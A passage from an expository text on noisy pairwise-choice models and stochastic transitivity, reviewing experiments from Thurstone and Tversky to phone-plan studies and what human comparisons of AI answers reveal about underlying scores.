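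Imperfect inference could still be a fixed mistake that participants repeat. In the third experiment, participants therefore saw every sequence twice, some time apart, without being told. A fixed mistake would lead to the same wrong choice both times, whereas random errors would often lead to different choices. About a third of the departure from ideal choice came from fixed mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, and the other two thirds was unstructured.

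"Unstructured" here means only that an error did not recur when the same sequence was repeated. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) compares noise in decisions with noise in people's confidence about them. It lists several possible causes of this unstructured noise, including changes in arousal, the influence of earlier trials and random shifts in where a person draws the line between two responses. Some of these are more like temporary changes in a person's state than errors in calculation.

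The card game also doesn't separate noise in evaluating alternatives from noise in computing a difference. With two decks, the evidence from each card is already a difference, namely how much more the card favors one deck than the other. The experiments do suggest that nearly all the noise enters before the last step in the model, choosing by the sign of the total, at least when the question is clear and has a right answer.

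Later work from the same group supports this view. *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating* (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart) reports that participants in a sequential categorization task were right 76.9% of the time, while optimal inference would have reached 87.0% even after allowing for visual errors. *Computation noise in human learning and decision-making* (Wyart, 2023) extends the claim to choices that people make for rewards, where researchers have often attributed variability to deliberate exploration. This matters for the model because choosing between options with uncertain rewards is closer to ordinary preference than sorting cards is.

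It is less clear why brains would tolerate so much noise. Glimcher argues that precision takes a lot of resources. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, suggest that noise may also be useful. They added random noise to the computations of artificial neural networks and found that a moderate amount helped the networks cope with uncertain conditions without further training. This shows that noise can have a function in such networks, but not that noise in humans exists for that reason.

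### Why some pairs are harder than others

So far every pair has had the same noise scale, apart from Thurstone's specimens that are individually hard to judge. But noise that comes from computing a difference should depend on which two alternatives the person is comparing. In an old example, which He and Natenzon trace to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child immediately picks it over the first bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony.

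A single noise scale cannot produce this pattern. If the plain bicycle and the pony have equal scores, the bicycle with the bell outscores both by the same amount, and a child should choose it over each equally often. The pattern arises because a child who overrates bicycles today overrates both of them, so the error cancels when the child compares the two bicycles but not when the child compares one of them with the pony.

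Thurstone's full law can represent this through r, the correlation between the two errors. Suppose the bell is worth 0.3 and each reaction has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors for the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.99, the noise scale for that pair is 0.14, and the child picks the bicycle with the bell 98% of the time. If the errors for the bicycle and the pony are uncorrelated, the noise scale is 1.41, and the child picks an option with the same 0.3 advantage only 58% of the time. Thurstone's simpler cases assume that the correlation doesn't vary between pairs.

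He and Natenzon study a more general formula, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976 and which they call the moderate utility model:

P(a chosen over b) = F((s(a) − s(b)) / d(a, b))

The distance d(a, b) measures how different the two alternatives are. It acts as a separate noise scale for each pair, so for a given difference in scores, more dissimilar alternatives have choice probabilities closer to one half. Thurstone's law with correlated errors is a special case in which the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions.

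The distance d(a, c) can never exceed d(a, b) + d(b, c), just as a direct route on a map is never longer than one through a third place. This limits the possible patterns of choice. The strength of a preference is the gap between the two scores divided by the distance. Suppose a usually beats b and b usually beats c, and let m be the weaker of those two strengths. The gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least m times (d(a, b) + d(b, c)), which is at least m times d(a, c). The strength of preference for a over c is therefore at least m.

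If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, a must beat c more than 60% of the time. (a could beat c exactly 60% of the time only if b also beat c 60% of the time.) He and Natenzon call this condition moderate transitivity. Their main result is that the converse also holds, so for any finite set of choice probabilities that satisfies the condition, some scores, distances and link function reproduce the probabilities exactly.

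The pattern also appears when people judge size. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Since the gap in area is the same, for the formula to fit both rates, the distance must be about 2.4 times as large for the second pair.

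Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials and call A to call C in 84%. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they would choose B over C 90% of the time, but they did so only 69% of the time. That is still above the 63% minimum that moderate transitivity requires.

Separate distances make the model more flexible, but it still excludes many patterns of choice. To measure how many, He and Natenzon compare moderate transitivity with the much looser requirement that a beats c more often than not. With three alternatives, moderate transitivity excludes a third of the possible rankings of the choice probabilities that the looser requirement allows. With four it excludes more than three quarters, and with five more than sixteen seventeenths. But the theorem concerns distances inferred from the choices themselves. To predict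 which comparisons will be hard before anyone makes them, we need to calculate the distances from the properties of the alternatives.

### Calculating the difficulty of a comparison

Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose such a calculation in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, based on the idea that trade-offs make comparisons hard. They take the difference between two alternatives on each feature, weight it by how much the feature matters, and add up these weighted differences, ignoring their signs, to get the distance. The gap divided by the distance is 1 when one alternative is at least as good on every feature, and it approaches 0 when large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel.

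In one illustration, phone plan y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data. Plan x costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. For someone who uses 12 gigabytes a month, x costs 5 cents more than y in fixed fees and $12 less in data, a net saving of $11.95. The ratio of the net saving to the sum of the two cost differences is 11.95/12.05, or 0.99. Plan x′ costs $21.05 more than y in fixed fees and $34.20 less in data. It saves more, $13.15, but its ratio is only 13.15/55.25, or 0.24. The model therefore predicts more mistakes when people choose between x′ and y than between x and y, even though choosing correctly saves more money.

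The measure also explains one way help could work. Suppose three features matter equally and an option with values (10, 7, 9) is compared with one with values (3, 15, 5). The first option has advantages of 7 and 4 and a disadvantage of 8, so the gap is 3 and the ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. If a helper does part of the addition by combining the first two features, without saying which option is better, the comparison becomes (3, 14, 9) against (3, 15, 5). The gap is still 3, but the ratio rises to 3/5, or 0.6.

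Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on 662 choices between phone plans with two to four kinds of fee. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. Each participant made 50 choices, including 10 repeated problems. Arithmetic determines which plan is cheaper, so a wrong choice must come from an error in working out the answer or from inattention, rather than from a change in the participant's tastes or a feature the researchers failed to record.

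At the highest ratios, where one plan was better on nearly every fee, participants contradicted themselves on about 5% of the repeated problems. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often. On the fitted line, the error rate falls from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. Holding the amount of money at stake constant doesn't change the slope. The results were virtually the same among the 82.5% of participants who said they had not used a calculator.

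People were partly aware of the difficulty. Their estimates of the chance that they had chosen wrongly fell from 25% to 13% over the same range, so they were too confident about the hard problems and not confident enough about the easy ones. Santiago Herce Castañón and colleagues found a more extreme version in six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a group of patterns. Participants adapted well when the patterns were faint, but when the patterns were clear and varied widely in tilt, which makes averaging harder, they were overconfident and failed to skip difficult trials. People's stated confidence therefore contains some information about this kind of noise but is an unreliable measure of it.

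The same idea applies to lotteries, where the distance is the average difference in payoff (or in the utility of the payoff) after lining up each lottery's outcomes from worst to best. Across nearly 10,000 lottery problems and over a million decisions, people contradicted themselves 16% of the time on the easiest problems by this measure and almost 30% on the hardest. These problems have no independently correct answer, and the gap itself is an estimate, but Shubatt and Yang checked that the result holds under several ways of estimating the gap.

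They also compared their model with cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice. Prospect theory makes different assumptions about how people value money and probabilities, and in this comparison it had ordinary logistic noise. It explained 59% of the variation in choice rates across lottery problems, while conventional expected utility with noise that depends on the distance explained 72%. For phone plans, their model explained 36% and the best rival 34%, and combining the two raised the figure to 42%. So for lotteries at least, a better description of the noise improved predictions more than a better description of the scores did. These comparisons treat everyone as a single typical chooser, so they don't show how well either model describes individuals.

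This kind of comparison noise is harmless on average when people choose between two options, because they still pick the better one more often than not, but this changes when they state prices. Most people choose a lottery with a 94% chance of paying $4.75 over one with a 19% chance of paying $23.50, yet they put a higher price on the $23.50 lottery. Economists have long regarded this as a puzzle about whether preferences are stable at all.

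Shubatt and Yang attribute the puzzle to how experimenters elicit prices. A participant goes through a list of sure amounts and marks where they would stop preferring the lottery. If the lottery is hard to compare with sure money, the mark shifts toward the middle of the list. The plausible amounts for the risky lottery run up to $23.50, so the middle is far above its average payoff of about $4.47, and the shift raises its price. The amounts for the safer lottery stop at $4.75, so any shift lowers its price.

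This explanation predicts that if participants instead state what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, the risky lottery will be easier to place and the safer one will get the higher value. In an experiment with 151 participants, the safer lottery did get the higher value, and the stated values agreed with the direct choices. An analogous experiment with delayed payments, in which participants gave either an equivalent sum today or an equivalent delay, had the same result.

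## How well the model describes human choices

The model rules out certain patterns of choice. Experimenters can look for these patterns even though they can't observe the scores or the noise, and they don't need to assume that the noise is normal or logistic.

### What one score and one noise scale rule out

Suppose a beats b more than half the time and b beats c more than half the time. If the noise is symmetric, a has a higher score than b, and b has a higher score than c. The score gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either. If every pair also has the same noise scale, a single increasing link function turns all three gaps into choice probabilities. Then a must beat c more often than a beats b and more often than b beats c, a condition called strong stochastic transitivity.

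When a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a also beat c at least half the time. The weak and strong versions are the two best known, according to He and Natenzon. Their moderate transitivity lies between the two and requires a to beat c at least as often as a beats b or b beats c, whichever happens less often.

Suppose a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time. The table shows what different results for a against c would mean.

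| a beats c | Condition satisfied | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | Strong | Bradley-Terry or Thurstone's Case V |
| 72% | Strong | One noise scale with an unusual link function |
| 65% | Moderate | Noise that depends on how different the two alternatives are |
| 55% | Weak | A separate noise scale for each pair, with no restrictions |
| 45% | None | No fixed scores, but possibly a ranking that changes between choices |

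Thurstone's full law, with its separate dispersions and correlations, guarantees only the moderate condition. If each pair can have any noise scale, the moderate condition may fail, but the weak condition still holds because the sign of the gap determines which alternative is chosen more often.

Lapses of attention can't explain a violation of strong transitivity if they are equally common for every pair, because the probability of choosing the higher-scored option still rises with the gap between the two scores. A bonus for the option shown first can't explain a violation either, if each pair appears equally often in both orders. Switching from logistic to normal noise doesn't explain it either.

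Strong transitivity is logically equivalent to a condition on replacing one opponent with another. If one alternative does better against c than against b, so must every other alternative. The model satisfies this condition because the probability that a beats b is F(s(a) − s(b)), so for any a, replacing b with c raises a's chances if c has a lower score than b and lowers them if c has a higher one. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, call the condition independence from irrelevant alternatives and credit Amos Tversky and Edward Russo with showing this equivalence in 1969.

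The proof that independence implies strong transitivity assumes that a contest between b and an identical copy of b is even. If b beats c more than half the time, then b does better against c than against its own copy. By independence, a must also do better against c than against b, which is half of what strong transitivity requires. The same argument applied to c's chances against a and b gives the other half.

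Strong transitivity is necessary for the model but not sufficient. With four alternatives, for instance, the model also requires that a beats b more often than c beats d exactly when a beats c more often than b beats d. This follows from adding s(b) − s(c) to both sides of s(a) − s(b) > s(c) − s(d). Most of the experiments below use triples, so they test only part of what the model implies.

### Gradual curves and good average fits

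The model's most basic prediction is that as an alternative improves, people choose it gradually more often. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, offered people bets to accept or refuse, keeping the possible loss fixed and varying the prize. As the prize grew, people accepted more often, without a sudden jump from never to always. Mosteller and Nogee treated the prize at which a person accepted half the time as the point of indifference, and found this point for seven different probabilities of winning.

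The points of indifference give a utility for each prize. If refusing the bet has utility 0 and losing the stake has utility −1, a prize that makes someone indifferent at a winning chance of p must have utility (1 − p)/p. For example, a prize that makes someone indifferent at a one-in-four chance has utility 3. The calculation assumes that the person's choice probabilities stay constant over the many repetitions.

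A gradual curve is good evidence against a sharp, fixed threshold. It is weak evidence for equal noise across comparisons, because each curve comes from choices between refusing and a series of bets that differ only in the prize. The noise could be much larger when the same person compares two dissimilar bets.

Thurstone tested the assumption of equal noise more directly in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*. He gave 250 pupils at a Chicago high school all 78 pairs from a list of 13 nationalities and other groups, and asked which of each pair they would rather associate with. He fitted scores under Case V, which assumes that all the dispersions are equal, and compared the predicted proportions with the observed ones. For example, the scores implied that 82.5% of pupils would prefer Canadians to Spaniards, and 79.9% did.

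The average error was 3.6 percentage points. When Thurstone let each group have its own dispersion, it fell to 2.5 points. With 250 pupils, chance alone would move an observed proportion by about 2 points on average, so the model with equal dispersions was already close. The better fit is also less impressive because the model had more freedom to match the data. The error was largest, at 5.8 points, for Jews, the group toward whom the pupils' attitudes varied most by Thurstone's estimates.

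These dispersions mostly describe differences between pupils, since each pupil judged each pair once. The same is true of Thurstone's study of 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, who judged which of two delinquent activities deserved the more severe punishment. *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* (Thurstone and Linacre, 2002) reports a reanalysis with a Bradley-Terry model, which put the 13 activities on nearly the same scale as Case V had. Only "gangster" and "beggar" fitted noticeably badly. The children judged the pairs again about a week later, after a film about a gambler. This time none of the activities fitted badly, though "gambler" had moved significantly. The scale values were also 5% less spread out, which Thurstone attributed to boredom or indifference. In the model, bored children have a larger noise scale, which makes the same gaps between scores look smaller.

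So a single scale can summarize a group's choices well. But a model that fits well on average can still fail on particular kinds of pairs, and the next experiments used pairs chosen to expose such failures.

### Similar options

In Tversky and Russo's experiment, inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against a smaller one of similar shape and 67% of the time against a smaller one of different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas. If the smaller rectangles also had equal scores, the two rates should have been the same. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of 1.7 for the first comparison and 0.7 for the second.

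The assumption of equal noise could still hold if shape affects how large a rectangle looks, because the two smaller rectangles could then have different scores. Given the inferred difference of 1, the inmates should pick one of the two in 74% of direct comparisons, and that same one should do better against a large rectangle of either shape. If similarity is the cause instead, the order of the two should reverse when the large rectangle changes shape, which fixed scores cannot explain.

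The túngara frogs show a simpler violation. They chose call B over A 63% of the time and A over C 84% of the time, so strong transitivity requires them to choose B over C more than 84% of the time. They did so only 69% of the time. No link function can account for this shortfall, although sampling error could account for part of it.

In Shubatt and Yang's study of choices between phone plans, larger trade-offs led to more mistakes even when the same amount of money was at stake. This is the most direct evidence that the error rate varies between pairs with the same score gap.

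It is less certain that the noise is what changes. In 1994 Mellers and Biagini proposed that when two options are similar on one feature, people give more weight to their differences on another. For example, a difference in pay might seem more important when two jobs have nearly the same commute than when their commutes are very different. This would increase the effective gap between the scores rather than reduce the noise. Choice probabilities depend only on the gap divided by the noise scale, so either explanation can produce the same probabilities. Under both explanations, a model with one score per alternative and one noise scale for all pairs cannot account for these choices.

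According to Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), early research on both choice and similarity judgments assumed that people convert alternatives into a "common currency", such as utility. Experiments soon showed that this assumption failed to explain many results, and researchers turned to theories of how people compare the alternatives.

### Choices that go in a circle

If each alternative has a fixed score and the noise is symmetric, even if unequal, choices cannot form a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a. Such a cycle violates weak transitivity, so testing for weak transitivity tests whether the scores themselves exist. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed two experiments to produce these cycles.

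The first experiment used five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those small differences and choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e for its better chance of winning.

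He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They then made each choice 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. These are the first participant's choices:

| | Over b | Over c | Over d | Over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| Chose b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
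| Chose c | | | 80% | 60% |
| Chose d | | | | 85% |

This student chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, each at least 75% of the time. Strong transitivity would require the student to choose a over e more than 85% of the time, but the student did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations were statistically significant by his tests for five of the six.

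One participant later said he had picked the gamble with the higher prize when the two were close together and the one with the higher chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The rule is more sensible than its circular choices suggest. The expected value rises from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e, so taking the higher prize between neighbors costs at most 12 cents on average. Between a and e, which differ by 37 cents, the rule picks the gamble with the higher expected value. Tversky thought that such shortcuts could approximate a person's "true preference" very well in ordinary life, because the alternatives people face are not usually designed to exploit them. On that view, a score might exist in the evaluative sense, and the circle would come from a systematic error that depends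 on which two gambles the person is comparing.

The spacing of the gambles mattered too. Tversky gave another 36 students a short version with three sets of gambles. Thirteen students showed the pattern with the original set, 6 with larger steps in probability, and 8 with smaller steps in prize.

In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions stressed that intellectual ability mattered most but that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and built sets of five applicants to match the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. Each step up in intellectual ability came with a step down on the other two features. Students chose the less able applicant in 140 of 180 choices (78%) when the two were one step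 apart, but in only 2 of 45 (4%) when they were four steps apart. None of the students realized that their preferences were intransitive.

People can choose in a circle even when they take every difference into account. Suppose a reader rates three answers for clarity, completeness and brevity, and gives them (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 4). The reader compares two answers feature by feature and squares the differences, which gives large ones extra weight. The first answer beats the second by 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, and the second beats the third by 9 − 4 − 4 = 1. But the third beats the first by 16 − 1 − 1 = 14. Tversky proved that when people add up feature-by-feature advantages in this way and there are at least three features, transitivity holds for all alternatives only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size. The sum then equals the difference between two total scores.

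He also described a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. The final price is $2,593, and the buyer realizes they would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for the extras. We rarely notice such circular preferences outside the laboratory, because we seldom compare the final result with the first option we rejected.

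### Rankings that change between choices

A person's majority choices can form a circle even if they have a consistent ranking every time they choose. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the alumni center first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni center, library. Two times in three, she picks the alumni center over the library, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center just as often.

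This possibility calls for a different test. Suppose a person has some ranking on each occasion. Whenever it puts a above b and b above c, it must put a above c. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, both must hold at least 30% of the time, so a must beat c at least 30% of the time. In general,

P(a over c) ≥ P(a over b) + P(b over c) − 1

For up to five alternatives, pairwise choice probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings if and only if every ordered triple of distinct alternatives (a, b, c) satisfies the triangle inequality P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1, where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b.

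Choices can satisfy either the triangle inequality or weak transitivity without satisfying the other. The academic's choices satisfy the triangle inequality but not weak transitivity. Someone who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c 70% of the time satisfies weak transitivity but not the triangle inequality, which requires choosing a over c at least 80% of the time.

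Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle test to Tversky's gambles. Six of the eight participants had choice proportions that violated at least one of the inequalities, but only one participant's violations were statistically significant. For the first participant, a beat d 45% of the time and d beat e 85% of the time, so a should have beaten e at least 30% of the time, but it did so only 15% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, chance could explain this shortfall of 15 points. It is about one standard error, and the test of all the inequalities together gave a p-value of 0.34.

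Even Tversky's original conclusion about weak transitivity depends on the statistical method. When the observed proportions violate the hypothesis, the best-fitting probabilities it allows lie on its boundary, where the standard significance test does not apply. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985 with a corrected test and found only one significant violation. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favored Tversky's conclusion, but the rival models it compared did not include mixtures of rankings.

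A person who is indifferent between all the options would also produce circles by accident. If a coin flip decided which gamble in each pair was chosen more often, five gambles would produce at least one circle 88% of the time. This is a reason to distrust small studies that force people to choose, but indifference doesn't explain Tversky's results well, because accidental circles should run in both directions equally often and his ran in the predicted direction.

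Regenwetter and colleagues also ran the gamble experiment again with 18 undergraduates they had not screened. They used versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, a second set with equal expected values, and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches or movie rentals. Each student made 20 choices for every pair. Only 2 of the 54 sets of choices violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student. Among 107 sets of group data from earlier studies, there were four significant violations, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

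With 20 choices per pair, their test would correctly reject an average of 77% of randomly chosen patterns that violate the inequalities. Its power is probably lower for a mild circle than for more extreme violations. The two experiments also differ in screening. Tversky selected participants beforehand. This did not create the circles, because his test sessions used fresh choices, but it makes his results weak evidence of how common circles are.

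Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. He proposes that people can have stable preferences for a while and also make errors, so one choice can help predict the next. On this account, if the academic answers ten questions on a Monday, her answers all reflect the same ranking, and analyzing them as ten independent draws would be a mistake.

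This debate is about whether people's preferences are transitive at each moment, but that kind of transitivity would not be enough to support the model. The academic has no fixed score for the library, and no single set of scores with symmetric noise reproduces her choices. Choices can also pass the triangle test while violating strong transitivity by a wide margin. The frogs' choices pass the triangle test easily, since 63% and 84% on two of the pairs require only 47% on the third.

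### Repeated judgments of AI answers

The simplest measure of noise in annotators' comparisons of AI answers is how often the same person makes the same choice when shown a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators did so 68% of the time after three days. If the higher-scoring answer had the same probability p of being chosen in every pair, two independent judgments would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 if the noise is logistic.

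On this assumption, a person's earlier choice would predict their later one 68% of the time, and knowing which answer had the higher score would predict it 80% of the time. The same calculation gives choice probabilities of about 85% for pairs in which people had first called one answer "much better" and 71% for "slightly better". These numbers are rough. The standard error of the 68% is at least 5 points, and probably more because only ten people supplied the judgments.

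The raw figure of 68% also looks better than it is, because two coin flips agree half the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends measures that correct for chance when comparing different annotators. A similar correction puts 68% only 36% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and argue that disagreement between people on subjective questions can instead be informative. Repeated judgments by one person avoid that ambiguity, because the person's background and values are unlikely to change in three days. But they may have changed their mind, learned something or wanted a different kind of answer, so the retest overstates the noise within a single sitting. The noise scale may also vary during a sitting. Kraus and Kroll warn that long or complex tasks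 tire people and cause errors, and they recommend short sessions and practice rounds.

The retest can't reveal circles, because people compared only two answers to each question. Data with one judgment per pair could contain many circles and still be consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, because noise alone can produce them. Three answers with equal scores form a circle a quarter of the time. If their scores are spaced 1 apart and the noise is logistic, they do so 13% of the time.

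A proper test for circular preferences would have the same people judge all three pairs many times, as Tversky's participants did. This is harder with written answers than with gambles, because readers may recognize a text and remember their earlier choice. Using a language model as the judge would avoid the memory problem, but any circular preferences would be evidence about that model's judgments rather than people's.

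### Which assumption fails more often

The assumption that all comparisons are equally noisy fails more often than the assumption that each alternative has a score. Equal noise fails for rectangles, mating calls and phone plans, even when researchers don't screen participants or tailor the alternatives to them. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) that are too large and consistent to be chance are harder to find. Tversky produced them with a series of alternatives in which each step was small enough that people tend to ignore it, but the difference between the first and last was large enough to notice. He also selected the people most likely to respond this way.

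Part of this difference may come from where researchers have looked. Tversky listed seven earlier studies of preference that found no significant violations of weak transitivity, and suggested that they found none because their tests were weak and they had no theory of where to look. Many circular preferences could also be too mild to detect with 20 choices per pair. But on present evidence, it is usually reasonable to give the higher score to the option that wins most of the time. It is much riskier to infer that the gap in scores is larger in a pair with a 90% win rate than in one with a 70% win rate, especially if the 90% pair is easier to compare.

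## What choice frequencies can and cannot reveal about the scores

Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of every choice probability, a researcher might be unable to determine some facts about the scores, because different sets of scores can produce the same probabilities. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Whether choice frequencies identify the scores depends mainly on what the researcher can assume about the noise.

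### When the researcher knows the noise distribution

If the researcher knows the link function F, and it is the same for every pair, they can run it backwards from a choice probability p to the gap:

s(a) − s(b) = F⁻¹(p)

With logistic noise, F⁻¹(p) is the log-odds, so a choice probability of 88% means a gap of 2.

Choice frequencies determine the gaps between scores but not the scores themselves. Scores of 2.5 and 1.5 have the same gap as scores of 102.5 and 101.5, so adding a constant to every score changes no choice probability. The researcher therefore cannot tell from comparisons whether two answers about flat bread are both excellent or both useless. If the alternatives fall into two groups and nobody compares an answer in one with an answer in the other, a different constant can be added to each group's scores, and the researcher cannot rank answers across the groups.

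The unit of the scores is also a convention. If we double every score and also double the noise, each sum of gap and noise doubles but keeps its sign, so every choice stays the same. We therefore measure scores in units of the noise scale. If two people have the same inferred gap, one may still care twice as much about the difference as the other and be twice as erratic.

The unit of the scores doesn't matter for ranking alternatives, but it does when the score also represents another quantity. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) try to recover an expert's beliefs, for example about which settings of a learning algorithm will work best. They define a setting's score as the logarithm of the probability density the expert assigns to it. Suppose the expert picks setting A over setting B 75% of the time. If the noise is logistic with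 scale 1, the expert considers A three times as plausible as B. If the scale is 2, the same 75% means nine times as plausible. Mikkola and colleagues therefore include the noise level explicitly in their model and call it crucial for identifying the beliefs.

### Why noise carries information about strength

Without noise, a person always picks the alternative with the higher score, whether the gap is 0.01 or 5. Even an unlimited number of choices would then reveal only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

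Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that noisy choices can reveal the size of a reward when perfectly rational choices can't. In their setup, one action has an unknown whole-number reward of at least 1, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so watching them reveals nothing about the size of its reward. A person with logistic noise of scale 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Each possible reward produces a different frequency, so the frequency identifies the reward.

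In practice, choice frequencies give a usable estimate of the gap between two scores only when mistakes are reasonably common. With a reward of 10, the person takes the wrong action about once in 22,000 choices, and with a reward of 11, about once in 60,000. Too much noise also makes the gap hard to estimate, because every choice probability is then close to one half. For a fixed number of comparisons and logistic noise of known scale, the estimate is most precise when the noise scale is about 0.4 times the gap, which means the person chooses the better alternative about 92% of the time.

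Chan and colleagues also simulated people with other flaws, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried, at some strength, made behavior more informative than perfect rationality did, given enough data. But in these comparisons the learner knew exactly which flaw the person had and how strong it was.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about sequences of actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a sequence's score is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less. If people compare all possible sequences, including fragments, with logistic noise of known scale, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every step that can occur. The constant that could usually be added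 to every score is also fixed, because one of the alternatives is the empty sequence, whose score is 0 by definition. If people compare only complete sequences, the constant is free again.

Noiseless comparisons of the same fragments never determine the unit. In some environments they reveal little more than how the steps rank against each other and which are better than nothing. In other environments they identify everything except the unit, because the order of many different sums limits the sizes of their parts. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal strength in this way.

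With enough alternatives, though, the researcher need not know the shape of the noise, provided that it is the same for every pair. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, use the frequency reading of the score, on which a larger gap simply means a higher choice probability. They report a theorem from Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that guarantees that such scores exist under three conditions:

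- If one alternative beats a less than a share q of the time and another beats a more than q of the time, some alternative beats a exactly q of the time.
- If a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d.
- The probability that a beats c depends continuously on the probabilities for a against b and b against c.

Any two sets of scores that fit the same choices then differ only in their zero and their unit.

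Suppose a beats b 80% of the time, and we find an alternative c that a beats exactly as often as c beats b. Equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so c's score is halfway between the other two. Repeating this between a and c, and between c and b, divides the original gap into quarters, and another round divides it into eighths. Once the scale is fine enough, we can plot choice probabilities against gaps and read off the shape of F.

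The method needs a supply of in-between alternatives, such as sums of money. With only three alternatives, the choice frequencies determine much less about the scores. Suppose a beats b 80% of the time, b beats c 65% of the time and a beats c 88% of the time. If we set c's score to 0 and a's to 1, then b's score must be below 0.5, because a's lead over b is larger than b's lead over c. Without knowing F, we can't say where between 0 and 0.5 it lies. If we know the noise is logistic, b's score is 0.31.

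The reasoning also fails for pairs where the noise never changes the choice. Davidson and Marschak cite an old adage of psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". People always take six cents over five cents and $50 over nothing. If equal choice frequencies implied equal score differences, the two pairs would have the same score difference, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd".

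### When a larger gap has a lower win rate

All of this assumes that the noise scale is the same for every pair, but the experiments with rectangles and phone plans suggest that it often isn't. For example, two short answers to the bread question that differ in a single sentence might have a gap of only 0.5, but be so easy to compare that the noise scale is 0.25. With normal noise, the better one would win 98% of the time. A short answer and a list of nine causes might have a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1, so the better one would win only 84% of the time, even though the gap is larger.

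If we assume equal noise when fitting the scores, we estimate a gap of 2 between the similar answers and 1 between the dissimilar ones. The true gap between the dissimilar answers is twice the gap between the similar ones. Repeating these two comparisons any number of times would only confirm the choice frequencies of 98% and 84%, so it would not correct the error.

A third comparison can show that something is wrong, but not what. Let a and b be the two short answers and c the list, with scores of 1.5, 1 and 0. If the noise scale for a against c is also 1, a beats c 93% of the time. Equal noise would have predicted 99.9%, so the researcher can tell that the noise scale varies. But at least two explanations fit all three frequencies exactly:

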